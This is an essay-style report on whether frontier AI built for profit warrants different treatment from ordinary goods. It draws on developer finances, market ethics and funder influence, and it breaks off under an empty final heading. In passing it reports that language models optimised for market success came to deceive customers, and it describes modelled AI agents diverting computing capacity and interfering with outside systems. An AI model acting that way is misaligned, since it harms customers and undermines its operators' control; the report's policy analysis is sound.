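# For-Profit Development of Frontier AI and the Case for Treating It Differently from Ordinary Goods

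## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies build most of it, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. They fund the work with investors' money and sales, as carmakers and drug companies do. Few people object when a company sells a car or a medicine for profit. Many people accept that profit is a good reason to make things, but think frontier AI is different because of what it may do in future. This report calls their reasoning the special-case argument.

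Cars and medicines are complicated examples because both are sold for profit but under different rules from goods such as furniture. In most countries a drug company must get a regulator's approval before it sells a new medicine. A carmaker must meet safety standards, and the driver needs a licence and usually insurance. Whether a company may profit from a product is therefore a separate question from whether general law is enough to govern its sale.

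### How companies build and sell a frontier model

A model is a very large mathematical function. Its developer (an organisation that trains frontier AI, whatever its legal form) trains it by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, against examples, rather than writing its instructions by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. The developer first collects and cleans an enormous body of text, images and other data. Pre-training on that data takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web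 access.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer's total research spending is much higher, because most experiments never become a product. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went to the final training runs of models it released. A rival that learns which experiments worked can repeat the result for much less.

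Serving customers takes computing power too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Developers must book much of this capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use. By the end of September, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging the growth in demand by one year could bankrupt the company.

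Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, many of which pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes. Individuals can subscribe monthly. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer and keep a fee. OpenAI relies more on consumers. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, and the company began showing advertisements this year. In the third quarter it had about $10 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run.

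### Four terms

Commercialisation means funding research through investment or sales and directing it towards products that earn money. Anthropic's work on Claude's programming skills, which it sells to businesses, is a clear example. Research into how a model arrives at its answers is harder to classify when sales fund it but no product comes of it. Such research may not be directed towards earning money, though it might still help sales if customers prefer a model whose maker understands it.

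A special-interest funder has a financial, strategic or ideological stake in the outcome that the public does not share. Amazon is a clear example because it has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, rents it computing power, resells Claude and offers competing models. In 2015 Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, was also a donor to OpenAI, then a non-profit. It could expect no dividend from that gift, but it rents out computers and so gains when AI research grows. That made it a special-interest funder only if an indirect stake counts.

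Ordinary market supply is the sale of a good under general law (contract, liability, competition and consumer rules), with no rules written specifically for it. A kitchen chair is a plain example. A car is a borderline case, because anyone may buy one from any dealer at any price, but under safety rules written for cars. New medicines fall outside the definition. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. But AI is no longer governed by general law alone. Bengio and colleagues found that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some risk management practices compulsory, although most risk management by developers was still voluntary.

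The term "frontier AI" has no sharp boundary. The newest large models behind ChatGPT and Claude qualify under any definition. Brundage and colleagues limit the term to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, so a model can stop qualifying without changing. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, is a borderline case. Bengio and colleagues class it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks, but those tasks all concern molecules. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, avoid this difficulty by also counting leading models in specialised domains as frontier AI. The choice of definition matters because a narrow biological model could be dangerous even if it can't hold a conversation.

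### The special-case argument

The argument has five steps.

1. Developing a product for profit is not wrong in itself.
2. The presumption in favour of ordinary market supply rests on conditions: the costs fall mainly on the parties to the sale, people can correct mistakes, and those who cause harm can pay for it.
3. Frontier AI's likely future effects break those conditions.
4. Some different treatment would do better than general law.
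5. So governments and developers should treat frontier AI differently from ordinary goods.

Step 1 holds that profit is not wrong in itself, so the reason for treating frontier AI differently has to be something specific to frontier AI. An objection to profit itself would apply equally to thousands of other products. Step 1 is compatible with the view that the pursuit of profit makes a particular danger worse.

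General law works tolerably well for chairs, for the reasons given in Step 2. The buyer of a badly made chair bears most of the harm, and so has a reason to choose carefully. The maker hears of the fault and can fix the design or recall the batch. If a chair injures someone, the maker can pay damages, and that prospect encourages decent workmanship. If any of these conditions fails, the price no longer carries the right information. Economists call a harm an external cost when it falls on neither buyer nor seller and is left out of the price. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay for the harm it causes, so that the threat of damages deters it too little. Someone who believes that people have a right to trade as they please would defend markets on other grounds, though most versions of that right also exclude trades that injure a third person.

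No real good meets the conditions perfectly. Cars, for example, kill pedestrians, who had no part in the sale. Legislators responded by requiring insurance and setting safety standards, but still let carmakers make a profit. So a good warrants separate rules only if it falls far short of the conditions, and even then the rules don't have to interfere with the profit motive.

Step 3 is a forecast, and the argument depends mostly on it. A model that helped someone make a new pathogen would hurt people who had never used the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. A severe pandemic costs trillions of dollars, more than any developer could pay. Few supporters of the argument think catastrophe is more probable than not. They use "likely" to mean that the chance is real and the harm great enough for even a small chance to matter. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh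 describe the major risks of frontier AI as hard to anticipate fully or constrain in advance. They add that nobody yet understands well what would trigger the catastrophic ones.

Sellers of frontier AI make the same forecast. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI systems "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" unless developers act responsibly. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes this passage with some scepticism. The warning is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company selling shares has a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk, and this list ran to more than 90 pages. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else, and calls for a second kind of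 prospectus. The filing concentrates on investors because securities law is meant to protect people who buy shares, not bystanders to an AI accident.

Step 4 claims that some workable alternative would leave people better off than contract and liability law, even after counting the alternative's own costs. The argument needs this step because the failure of a condition does not show that such an alternative exists. The word "some" keeps the claim weak, since one good measure is enough to support it. Brundage and colleagues propose independent auditors with access to developers' confidential information. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want tests for dangerous capabilities before release wherever the harm would be widespread and hard to reverse.

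Steps 2 to 4 do not mention profit. The argument would apply equally to a charity or government department that trained the same model, because it would create the same external costs. Profit matters to the argument only if commercialisation makes the dangers in step 3 larger or more likely, for example by rushing a release or diverting money from safety work. That claim about how developers behave needs separate evidence.

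### Where the argument came from

OpenAI's founders gave an early and influential version of the argument, and made profit central to it. In its announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company whose goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders found it hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, or how much damage it could do if people built or used it wrongly. When such AI came within reach, they wanted a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

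This combines step 3 with a particular remedy, in which the different treatment would come from the developer's own legal form and require no new law. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, attributes to the founders the stronger belief that the public would suffer if a commercial entity with proprietary profit motives built human-level AI. The announcement makes the milder claim that freedom from financial obligations would let the researchers "better focus on a positive human impact", and it says they expected to work with companies.

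The announcement, as Conn (2015) reproduced it that day in *OpenAI Announced*, said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". Fortune (2026) reported that the word also disappeared from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings. Neither deletion is much evidence about how the company behaves.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter added competition as a second reason for concern. The Charter deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would typically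 apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The Charter also states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, and company directors ordinarily owe theirs to the company and its shareholders.

Two other passages of the Charter are in tension with these promises. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", and held that it had to be at the cutting edge of capability because advocacy alone would not be enough. Donors had pledged $1 billion in 2015, which would cover a little over nine days of Anthropic's spending on computing at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

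*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, does not include a promise to stop competing. Altman expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious safety problems together before the work goes further. He also wants key decisions about AI to go through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". He therefore looks at least partly to public institutions for the protection that OpenAI's founders in 2015 had expected from the right kind of laboratory.

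For-profit developers now accept the argument's main premise. Anthropic, which raised a record $81.3 billion on the stock market in November 2026, told investors that it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company". In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) finds that the leading companies all start from the thesis that AI matters too much "to be left to purely corporate incentives", but concludes that they all settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. If so, the developers are failing to act on the argument, but it may still be sound.

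### Three ways to reject it

Critics who deny step 1 object to profit itself. They think nobody should develop so important a technology for private gain, however safe it proves, and that anyone who makes the special-case argument concedes too much at the outset. These critics have to name something wrong with profit apart from the harm it may lead to. If they object only that investors push developers into recklessness, that is a reason to accept step 3.

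Other critics deny step 3 and hold that AI is an ordinary technology. They expect it to spread gradually and cause the kinds of harm that courts and existing regulators already know how to handle. They can add that a developer's warning about the immense power of its product also serves as advertising. They must explain why AI should still spread gradually and cause only familiar kinds of harm once systems are more capable than any that exist today.

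A critic can also accept the whole forecast but reject step 4 because the remedy would be worse than the problem. A regulator may know less than the companies it oversees, or write rules that only the largest of them can afford to follow. Strict rules in one country may move the work to another. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A critic of step 4 thinks the first mistake is worse. That view is hard to defend when the harm is irreversible, and it is a stronger objection to a licensing system than to a requirement that companies let auditors in.

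## Is it wrong in itself to develop AI for profit?

Step 1 of the special-case argument holds that developing a product for profit is not wrong in itself. Philosophers and economists were debating this long before computers existed. They disagree mainly about whether payment can make an act wrong if it would be fine to do for free.

### The case for profit

The best-known defence of profit is that people who pursue it usually have to give others something they want. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that a person who intends only their own gain "frequently" serves society better than if they had tried to. In the chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, he explained that everyone constantly needs help from other people and cannot rely on kindness alone to get it. The butcher and the baker supply dinner because it pays them to. In the same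 way, a programmer in Lagos can use Claude without anyone at Anthropic knowing or caring about her.

Smith did not think this always worked. He wanted the law to restrict some banking practices, and admitted that the restrictions would violate the bankers' natural liberty. The Levy Institute's *Adam Smith Doesn't Agree with You* quotes his argument that governments ought to restrain acts by a few people that "might endanger the security of the whole society". He compared the restrictions to laws requiring party walls, which stop fire from spreading between houses. According to Econlib's *Wealth of Nations Book 2*, he feared that competition would not correct these practices. His position resembles the special-case argument because he accepted profit in general but wanted separate rules for a trade that could ruin people outside it.

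In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman went further, arguing that managers have a duty to pursue profit because they work for a company's owners, who generally want as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". If an executive spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, Friedman held, the executive is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and choosing how to spend the proceeds, without being elected to do either. He also doubted that executives would spend the money well, because someone who knows how to run a company may know nothing about, say, inflation.

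On this view, the head of an AI company who delays a profitable model for a year to benefit humanity is spending the investors' money. Friedman made an exception for owners who want something other than profit, such as people who set up a charitable hospital. Shareholders who knowingly buy into a public benefit corporation have arguably agreed to some such spending. His complaint about unelected executives also applies to those who take risks, because deciding how much danger the public should accept from a new model is a political decision too.

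Friedman thought that such decisions belonged to governments and that companies should seek profit within "the rules of the game", meaning open competition without deception or fraud. That advice works only if the rules already cover the main ways a company can hurt people. An AI developer may release a model with a dangerous ability that is too new for any law or ethical custom to cover. Friedman's essay is a strong defence of step 1, but it gives managers little guidance on such hazards.

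### Whether payment can make an act wrong

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, political theorists at Georgetown University, defend an even broader claim in their book *Markets Without Limits*, that people may do for money whatever they may do for free. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, quotes their summary in the post *Brennan and Jaworski's "Markets Without Limits"*. They argue that the only reason nobody may sell nuclear weapons is that nobody may have them. They distrust the feeling that a sale is degrading, because such feelings change. Many Americans once opposed life insurance for children because they thought it treated children as financial assets, and in the 1920s and 1930s many people called parking meters "un-American".

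Brennan and Jaworski's thesis is weaker than the slogan. In a later paper, *If you can do it for free*, they claim only that some realistic way of structuring a market would make the sale permissible. A particular sale can still be wrong, such as selling a baseball bat to someone in a murderous rage. On the website of GISME, Georgetown's institute for the study of markets and ethics, they add that nobody should sell a guitar they have promised to give away.

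If Brennan and Jaworski are right, a developer that is morally permitted to give a model away is also permitted to sell it under some arrangement. A model too dangerous to sell under any arrangement would therefore be too dangerous to give away.

Votes are a hard case for Brennan and Jaworski. A citizen may vote as a friend asks, but most people think it wrong to take the friend's money for it. The philosopher Debra Satz (2023), in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*, points out that such a deal would distort the norm of one person, one vote even if both parties were fully informed and satisfied. Brennan and Jaworski reply that it is not wrong to pay someone to vote as they should, after careful thought about the public interest. The Volokh Conspiracy's blogger, who mostly agrees with them, doubts that anyone could separate such payments from ordinary vote-buying in practice. That doubt seems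 right, and it means that payment can sometimes matter in itself. Rejecting step 1 then requires showing that selling access to an AI model is like selling a vote.

The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Michael Sandel argue more generally that some things should be kept off the market because selling them corrupts them. Anderson argues that certain goods have their full value only under suitable social conditions, which a market may destroy. One of her examples is commercial surrogacy, in which a couple pays a woman to bear a child. Sandel argues that a country that hires private contractors to fight its wars changes the meaning of citizenship. Most citizens of such a country never have to think hard about going to war. Satz notes that in 2009 the United States had more private military contractors than troops in Afghanistan.

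Anderson's objection probably fits AI companions best. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 73% of whom had used chatbots for companionship or entertainment. One could argue that friendship loses its value when a company sells it by monthly subscription. But code is still useful when people pay for it, and code is much of what Anthropic sells. The same model can write code and act as a companion, so the objection applies to one use of frontier AI and does not show that companies are wrong to develop the model for profit.

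Sandel's worry about soldiers also applies to the decision to build frontier AI. If building it puts everyone at risk, perhaps citizens should decide together whether to do so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called it "an *insane* proposition" that the US government would let "a random SF startup" develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper that favours taking AI research out of for-profit hands, quotes the remark. But Aschenbrenner's complaint is about who gets to decide, so it applies to any private developer, including a charity that built superintelligence without asking anyone.

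### Satz's four marks of a noxious market

Satz rejects the idea that some markets are objectionable because they corrupt the social meaning of the goods sold. In *Noxious Markets*, a chapter of her book *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she considers diamonds whose sale pays for civil wars. People object to this trade because it prolongs the killing and because most of those it affects have no say in it, not because of what diamonds mean socially. Satz identifies four marks of a noxious market: weak agency, vulnerability, extreme harm to individuals and extreme harm to society. A market that has one of them to a high degree may need regulation, or in some cases a ban.

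Agency is weak when the people a sale affects do not understand it or have no part in it. Satz includes later generations, who have no say when someone sells a rainforest's timber. Frontier AI fits this description well. Neither a developer nor its customers ask people in other countries before the release of a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Buyers and sellers also know too little, because some of a model's abilities are discovered only after release. Satz makes a similar point about the *Titanic*. In her account, passengers could buy tickets with or without a guaranteed place in a lifeboat. Because they believed the ship was unsinkable, their choice of ticket does little to justify the outcome.

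Vulnerability means that one party needs the deal so badly, or understands it so little, that the other can exploit them. Satz's examples include poor countries that take rich countries' toxic waste for money. Most of the people and businesses that now pay for AI are not in that position. A bank that dislikes one developer's terms, for example, can go to another. Children are an exception. Kommers and Holtzman cite a British survey in which 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, although the services' terms required users to be at least 13. Satz also counts buyers as vulnerable when they urgently need a good that has few suppliers. Hospitals would be vulnerable in this sense if they came to depend on two or three developers.

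Satz counts harm to individuals as extreme when it leaves their most basic interests unmet, as when some people starve because they cannot afford the market price of grain. An AI-assisted pandemic would easily qualify, but it is a forecast, so this part of the case is only as strong as step 3. AI already does serious harm to some people. Bengio and colleagues give the example of intimate images made without the subject's consent, which cause psychological and social harm to the victim but not to the developer. Such images can ruin someone's life, though the harm to many victims would not meet Satz's threshold.

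Satz counts a market as extremely harmful to society when it stops people from dealing with one another as equals, for instance by making some of them servile or by letting the rich buy control of government. Under this definition, a pandemic that killed millions would count mainly as harm to individuals. Frontier AI would have this fourth mark if a few companies gained power over elected governments, or if AI propaganda stopped voters from judging for themselves. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found in experiments that optimising language models for success with buyers, voters or social media users can make them misaligned, meaning that they behave in ways people do not want, such as deceiving customers. This is evidence for one way in which markets might damage public debate, but it falls far short of showing that they have undermined a democracy.

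So frontier AI already involves weak agency, and it would also involve extreme harm to individuals if the forecasts are right. Neither problem depends on the seller's profit. If the developer gave the model away, outsiders would have no more say and a pandemic would be no less deadly. Satz also wants the remedy to match the problem. She suggests giving people better information where agency is weak, and redistributing income or providing an alternative to the market where people are vulnerable. She warns that a ban may only drive a trade underground, as has happened with kidneys.

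### How Heath connects profit to its conditions

The philosopher Joseph Heath's theory of business ethics explains both why profit is acceptable and when it stops being so. He starts from an economic theorem that, under ideal conditions, competition between self-interested buyers and sellers produces a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue, 2022) lists some of these conditions: nobody has the power to set prices, trading costs nothing, and outsiders are harmed only through changes in price. When a condition isn't met, economists call this a market failure.

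In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), Heath compares business to football. A player about to kick the winning goal does not ask how he would feel if the other team did the same to him, and a petrol station owner cutting prices need not ask this about the station across the road. Society excuses both from the golden rule because competition has good results overall.

Heath uses the same reasoning to set limits on profit. If good results justify the pursuit of profit, they do not justify profit that a company makes by exploiting a market failure. A car dealer who hides a fault, for example, gets a higher price only because the buyer does not know about it. Heath thinks companies should keep external costs low, reduce gaps in information between buyer and seller, and not oppose regulation that corrects market failures. In his view, Friedman mistakenly considered only a few of the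 conditions that make markets efficient, so companies could obey Friedman's rules and still do serious damage.

If profit is acceptable because of what markets normally achieve, it is acceptable only where markets can be expected to achieve it. This principle links step 1 of the special-case argument to step 2. Heath applies it to managers, while the special-case argument applies it to the law. Step 2 is the claim that general rules are enough for a product only if it meets the conditions on costs, mistakes and damages.

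Heath would say it is wrong, even where legal, for a developer to save $10 million by skipping a safety test and so expose strangers to danger. But he would let the same developer charge a very high price for a well-tested model. Developers have selfish reasons to be careful. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that customers may demand safe AI and that companies may fear costly regulation, though competition can weaken both incentives. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) sets out an economic model in which a company's AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work. The owner loses income and so has some reason to prevent this. But the owner has much less reason to prevent the losses that result if the agents interfere with systems outside the company or cause a disruption that spreads through systems many companies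 share.

Endörfer and Larue object that people can suffer terribly even when there is no market failure. They imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings. Customers switch to a new blue apple, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann starves while her competitor Bob prospers. An illustrator who loses her living because customers prefer cheap AI images is in a similar position. Heath would answer that competition does more good than harm, and that the state can use taxes to help those who lose out. Endörfer and Larue are right that efficiency alone does not justify letting Ann starve. But her case supports having a welfare state whatever the new product is, so it gives little reason to treat AI differently from other goods.

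Endörfer and Larue also argue that Heath's duty is hard to apply in real markets, which are never close to ideal. If managers must make only the deals that an ideal market would produce, they need information that nobody has. If they need only make deals that benefit both parties, the duty is too weak. Endörfer and Larue would therefore require mutual benefit, forbid discrimination, and forbid companies to exploit market failures that foreseeably cause serious harm. This version suits frontier AI better. A developer does not need to know what an ideal market would look like to see that it should not save money by exposing strangers to a foreseeable pandemic. But limiting the last rule to foreseeable harm leaves out dangers that nobody predicted, which may be a large omission for a technology this new.

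A reviewer of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* asks why a company would follow Heath's rules when it could legally make more money by ignoring them. Heath's theory gives ethical managers a reason to follow the rules, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop unethical managers from ignoring them. Step 5 is therefore addressed to governments as well as developers.

### Three developers and one hazardous model

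Suppose a charity, a government ministry and a company each build the same AI model, which is very good at finding security flaws in the software hospitals use. Hospitals will finish repairing the flaws on 1 December. Until then, there is a 2% chance each month that criminals will use the model to shut hospitals down. All three release it on 1 September with identical safeguards. The charity and the ministry charge nothing, while the company charges $20 a month.

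Assuming the price makes no difference to who uses the model, the company's release and the charity's each create three months of danger, or about a 6% chance of an attack. If an attack stops a patient's operation halfway, the patient is no better off because the model was free. So if the company's release is wrong, the charity's is too, and payment cannot be what makes them wrong.

The ministry could be treated differently because it answers to voters and so arguably has some authority to impose risks on them, but the charity, like the company, has no such authority. The company's managers may deserve more blame than the charity's, since it is arguably worse to endanger people for money than out of misguided kindness. But the difference in blame doesn't change the danger. A driver who speeds to earn a bonus is more blameworthy than one who speeds to reach a dying parent, but both put the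 same pedestrians at risk.

Now suppose the company needs revenue and releases the model on 1 June, three months before the others. The period of danger doubles, and the chance of an attack rises to about 11%. Profit matters here because it caused the company to hurry. The extra risk would have been the same if the charity had hurried to impress a donor or the ministry had hurried to release the model before an election. An early release might also do some good, for instance if hospitals used the model to find their own flaws sooner.

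The example also shows the difference between a wrongful sale and a hazardous product. When a judge takes a bribe to acquit an innocent defendant, the sale is wrongful because the judge should have acquitted without payment. Without the bribe, the acquittal would not be wrong. The hospital model is a hazardous product. If the company stopped charging for it, the model would still be dangerous, and the danger might grow as more people used it.

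The two problems therefore need different remedies. A law against charging for AI would make sense if selling it were wrong in itself, whereas a hazardous model needs tests, delays or limits on access. Payment can reduce a hazard, as when a government pays people to hand in illegal guns. A book review published by GISME quotes Brennan and Jaworski as leaving open whether trade in things that nobody ought to possess might sometimes improve matters.

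### Whether profit decides which AI gets built

A critic can reply that the charity, the ministry and the company in the thought experiment all build the same model, but in reality they would want different things and build different models. Kommers and Holtzman argue that no decision will affect the future of AI more than how companies plan to earn back their investment. They expect entertainment to become a main source of income, and point to social media, which began as a way to connect friends and became mostly a way to watch strangers. In January 2026 they also doubted that tools for work would bring in enough money. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, has since raised a record sum on the stock market, which suggests that Kommers and Holtzman underestimated the demand for them.

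The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think the industry's incentives favour the wrong tools for work. In their view, as summarised in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), companies are biased towards AI that automates jobs over AI that helps people do them. For example, a hospital might gain more from a system that helps nurses notice infections than from one that replaces its receptionists, but the saving on receptionists' wages is easier to see. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar concern that, as researchers, data and computing power concentrate in a few companies, more scientific effort goes into work that is lucrative but useful to few people.

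This reply does show that the thought experiment, by comparing three identical models, leaves out how profit affects which model gets developed. Profit could therefore have bad effects even if companies released only safe models, because better ones might never exist.

The influence of profit on which AI gets built does not show that profit is wrong in itself. A publisher of crime novels does nothing wrong by declining to print poetry, even if the world would be better with more poetry. Other funders have their own biases. A ministry may want AI for surveillance, and a charity may build whatever appeals to its donors.

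Critics also disagree about the remedy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* calls for all research and development to be "decoupled from the profit motive" and run by non-profit organisations under collective ownership. Acemoglu would keep the companies but change their financial incentives. According to *From Firms to Computation* (2025), he would tax labour and capital equally, so that companies gain no tax advantage from replacing workers with software. He would also direct research subsidies towards AI that complements workers. Kommers and Holtzman likewise want academics to look for profitable ways to benefit society, and cite plant-based meat as a precedent.

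Acemoglu's approach is the better first step, because it can correct the bias without giving up the investment that pays for frontier AI. Drug companies similarly neglect diseases that mainly affect the poor, so governments and charities fund the missing research. The reply therefore supports public funding for neglected kinds of AI more than it supports restrictions on companies that sell the other kinds.

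## Who pays for frontier AI research and what their interests change

A venture capitalist who funds frontier AI wants a return, a chipmaker wants a customer, and a donor may want the technology to be safe. These aims can affect research even if nobody falsifies a result, because funders help decide which questions researchers study and who sees the answers.

### The funders and what they want

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them later for much more. According to Anthropic (2026), the company raised $65 billion in a single private funding round in May, at a valuation of $965 billion. Sovereign funds, which invest a state's money, also look for returns. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* lists MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi's government, among OpenAI's investors. A state may also hope its investment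 will bring access to the technology, and outsiders can rarely tell how much that motive matters.

Cloud and chip companies that invest in AI developers want customers as well as returns. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that, in the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft could receive six times its investment in sales, though it has to pay to run the computers. A year later Microsoft joined Google, Nvidia and four other chip companies in buying another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. Like Amazon, these suppliers can gain from AI research even if the developer never makes a profit. They have less reason to welcome research that would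 reduce the need for chips.

Public shareholders are the newest group of funders. Anthropic's record share sale in November came to $93.5 billion after the banks running it took up their option on extra shares. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Most of these shareholders want the price to rise, and they can sell on any trading day if they lose confidence.

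Governments pay for AI partly to gain a strategic advantage. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security. Investors provide far more. Governments play a larger role in published research, especially in China, where state institutions produced about a quarter of AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

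Some donors and investors fund AI developers to advance a cause. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why the American grant-maker recommended giving OpenAI, then still a non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work jointly with another board member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research it would fund. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more work on alignment, which is research into making AI systems do what people intend.

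Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Karnofsky. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement, and calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy planned to check later whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. That is hard to judge from outside, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky on its board. But $30 million was a low price for a formal say in governing a company that investors valued at $500 billion eight years later.

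Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long warned about the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. He received shares, so unlike a grant-maker, he stands to make money if the company prospers. His concern about AI's dangers and his financial interest agree as long as the safest course for Anthropic is also a profitable one, but they could conflict if it isn't.

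### How funders influence research

The simplest way to influence research is to pay for some questions and not others. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) looks for this effect in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It uses the acknowledgements to identify each paper's funders, then compares the fields that the papers cite. In industry-funded papers, 77% of citations went to the ten fields those papers cited most, compared with 75% in papers with public or non-profit funding and 72% in papers with none. So industry funding is associated with a slightly narrower range of topics in published work, but the study could not measure what companies choose to investigate privately.

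Investors can also attach conditions to their money. In 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank threatened to cut its $30 billion investment in OpenAI to $20 billion unless the company restructured by the end of the year, according to Quartz. OpenAI met the condition that October when it restructured as a public benefit corporation. SoftBank's threat may not have caused the change, because Microsoft also needed to renegotiate its access to OpenAI's technology, and researchers were leaving for competitors that could offer them shares. But the threat shows that an investor was willing to make $10 billion depend on how a developer organised itself. Such a condition can affect research for years, because it changes whose interests managers have to consider when they set the budget.

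Companies that control computing power have influence over research they do not pay for. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. A university that wanted to train a frontier model would probably have to rent capacity from a company, at a price few universities could afford. Academics can study companies' models, but often only on the companies' terms. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 45 were available only through an interface that lets outsiders send requests to a model without seeing its weights. Researchers who need a developer's help with their next project have a reason to avoid embarrassing that developer. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which studies research on language-processing AI, warns that depending on companies for data and computing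 power makes universities vulnerable.

Developers also decide what to publish. According to Stanford HAI, they released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. Secrecy protects a developer from cheap copying, but it can also serve safety. Open Philanthropy initially disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because preventing misuse might require keeping some breakthroughs secret. Whatever the motive, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's safety claims.

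Companies seem to be publishing less AI research but documenting what they publish more carefully. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined whether papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 gave the details needed to repeat the work. Academic papers used to include more of these details, but papers with industry authors began to overtake them in 2018. Industry's share of the papers declined over the same period.

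### Campaign spending in 2026

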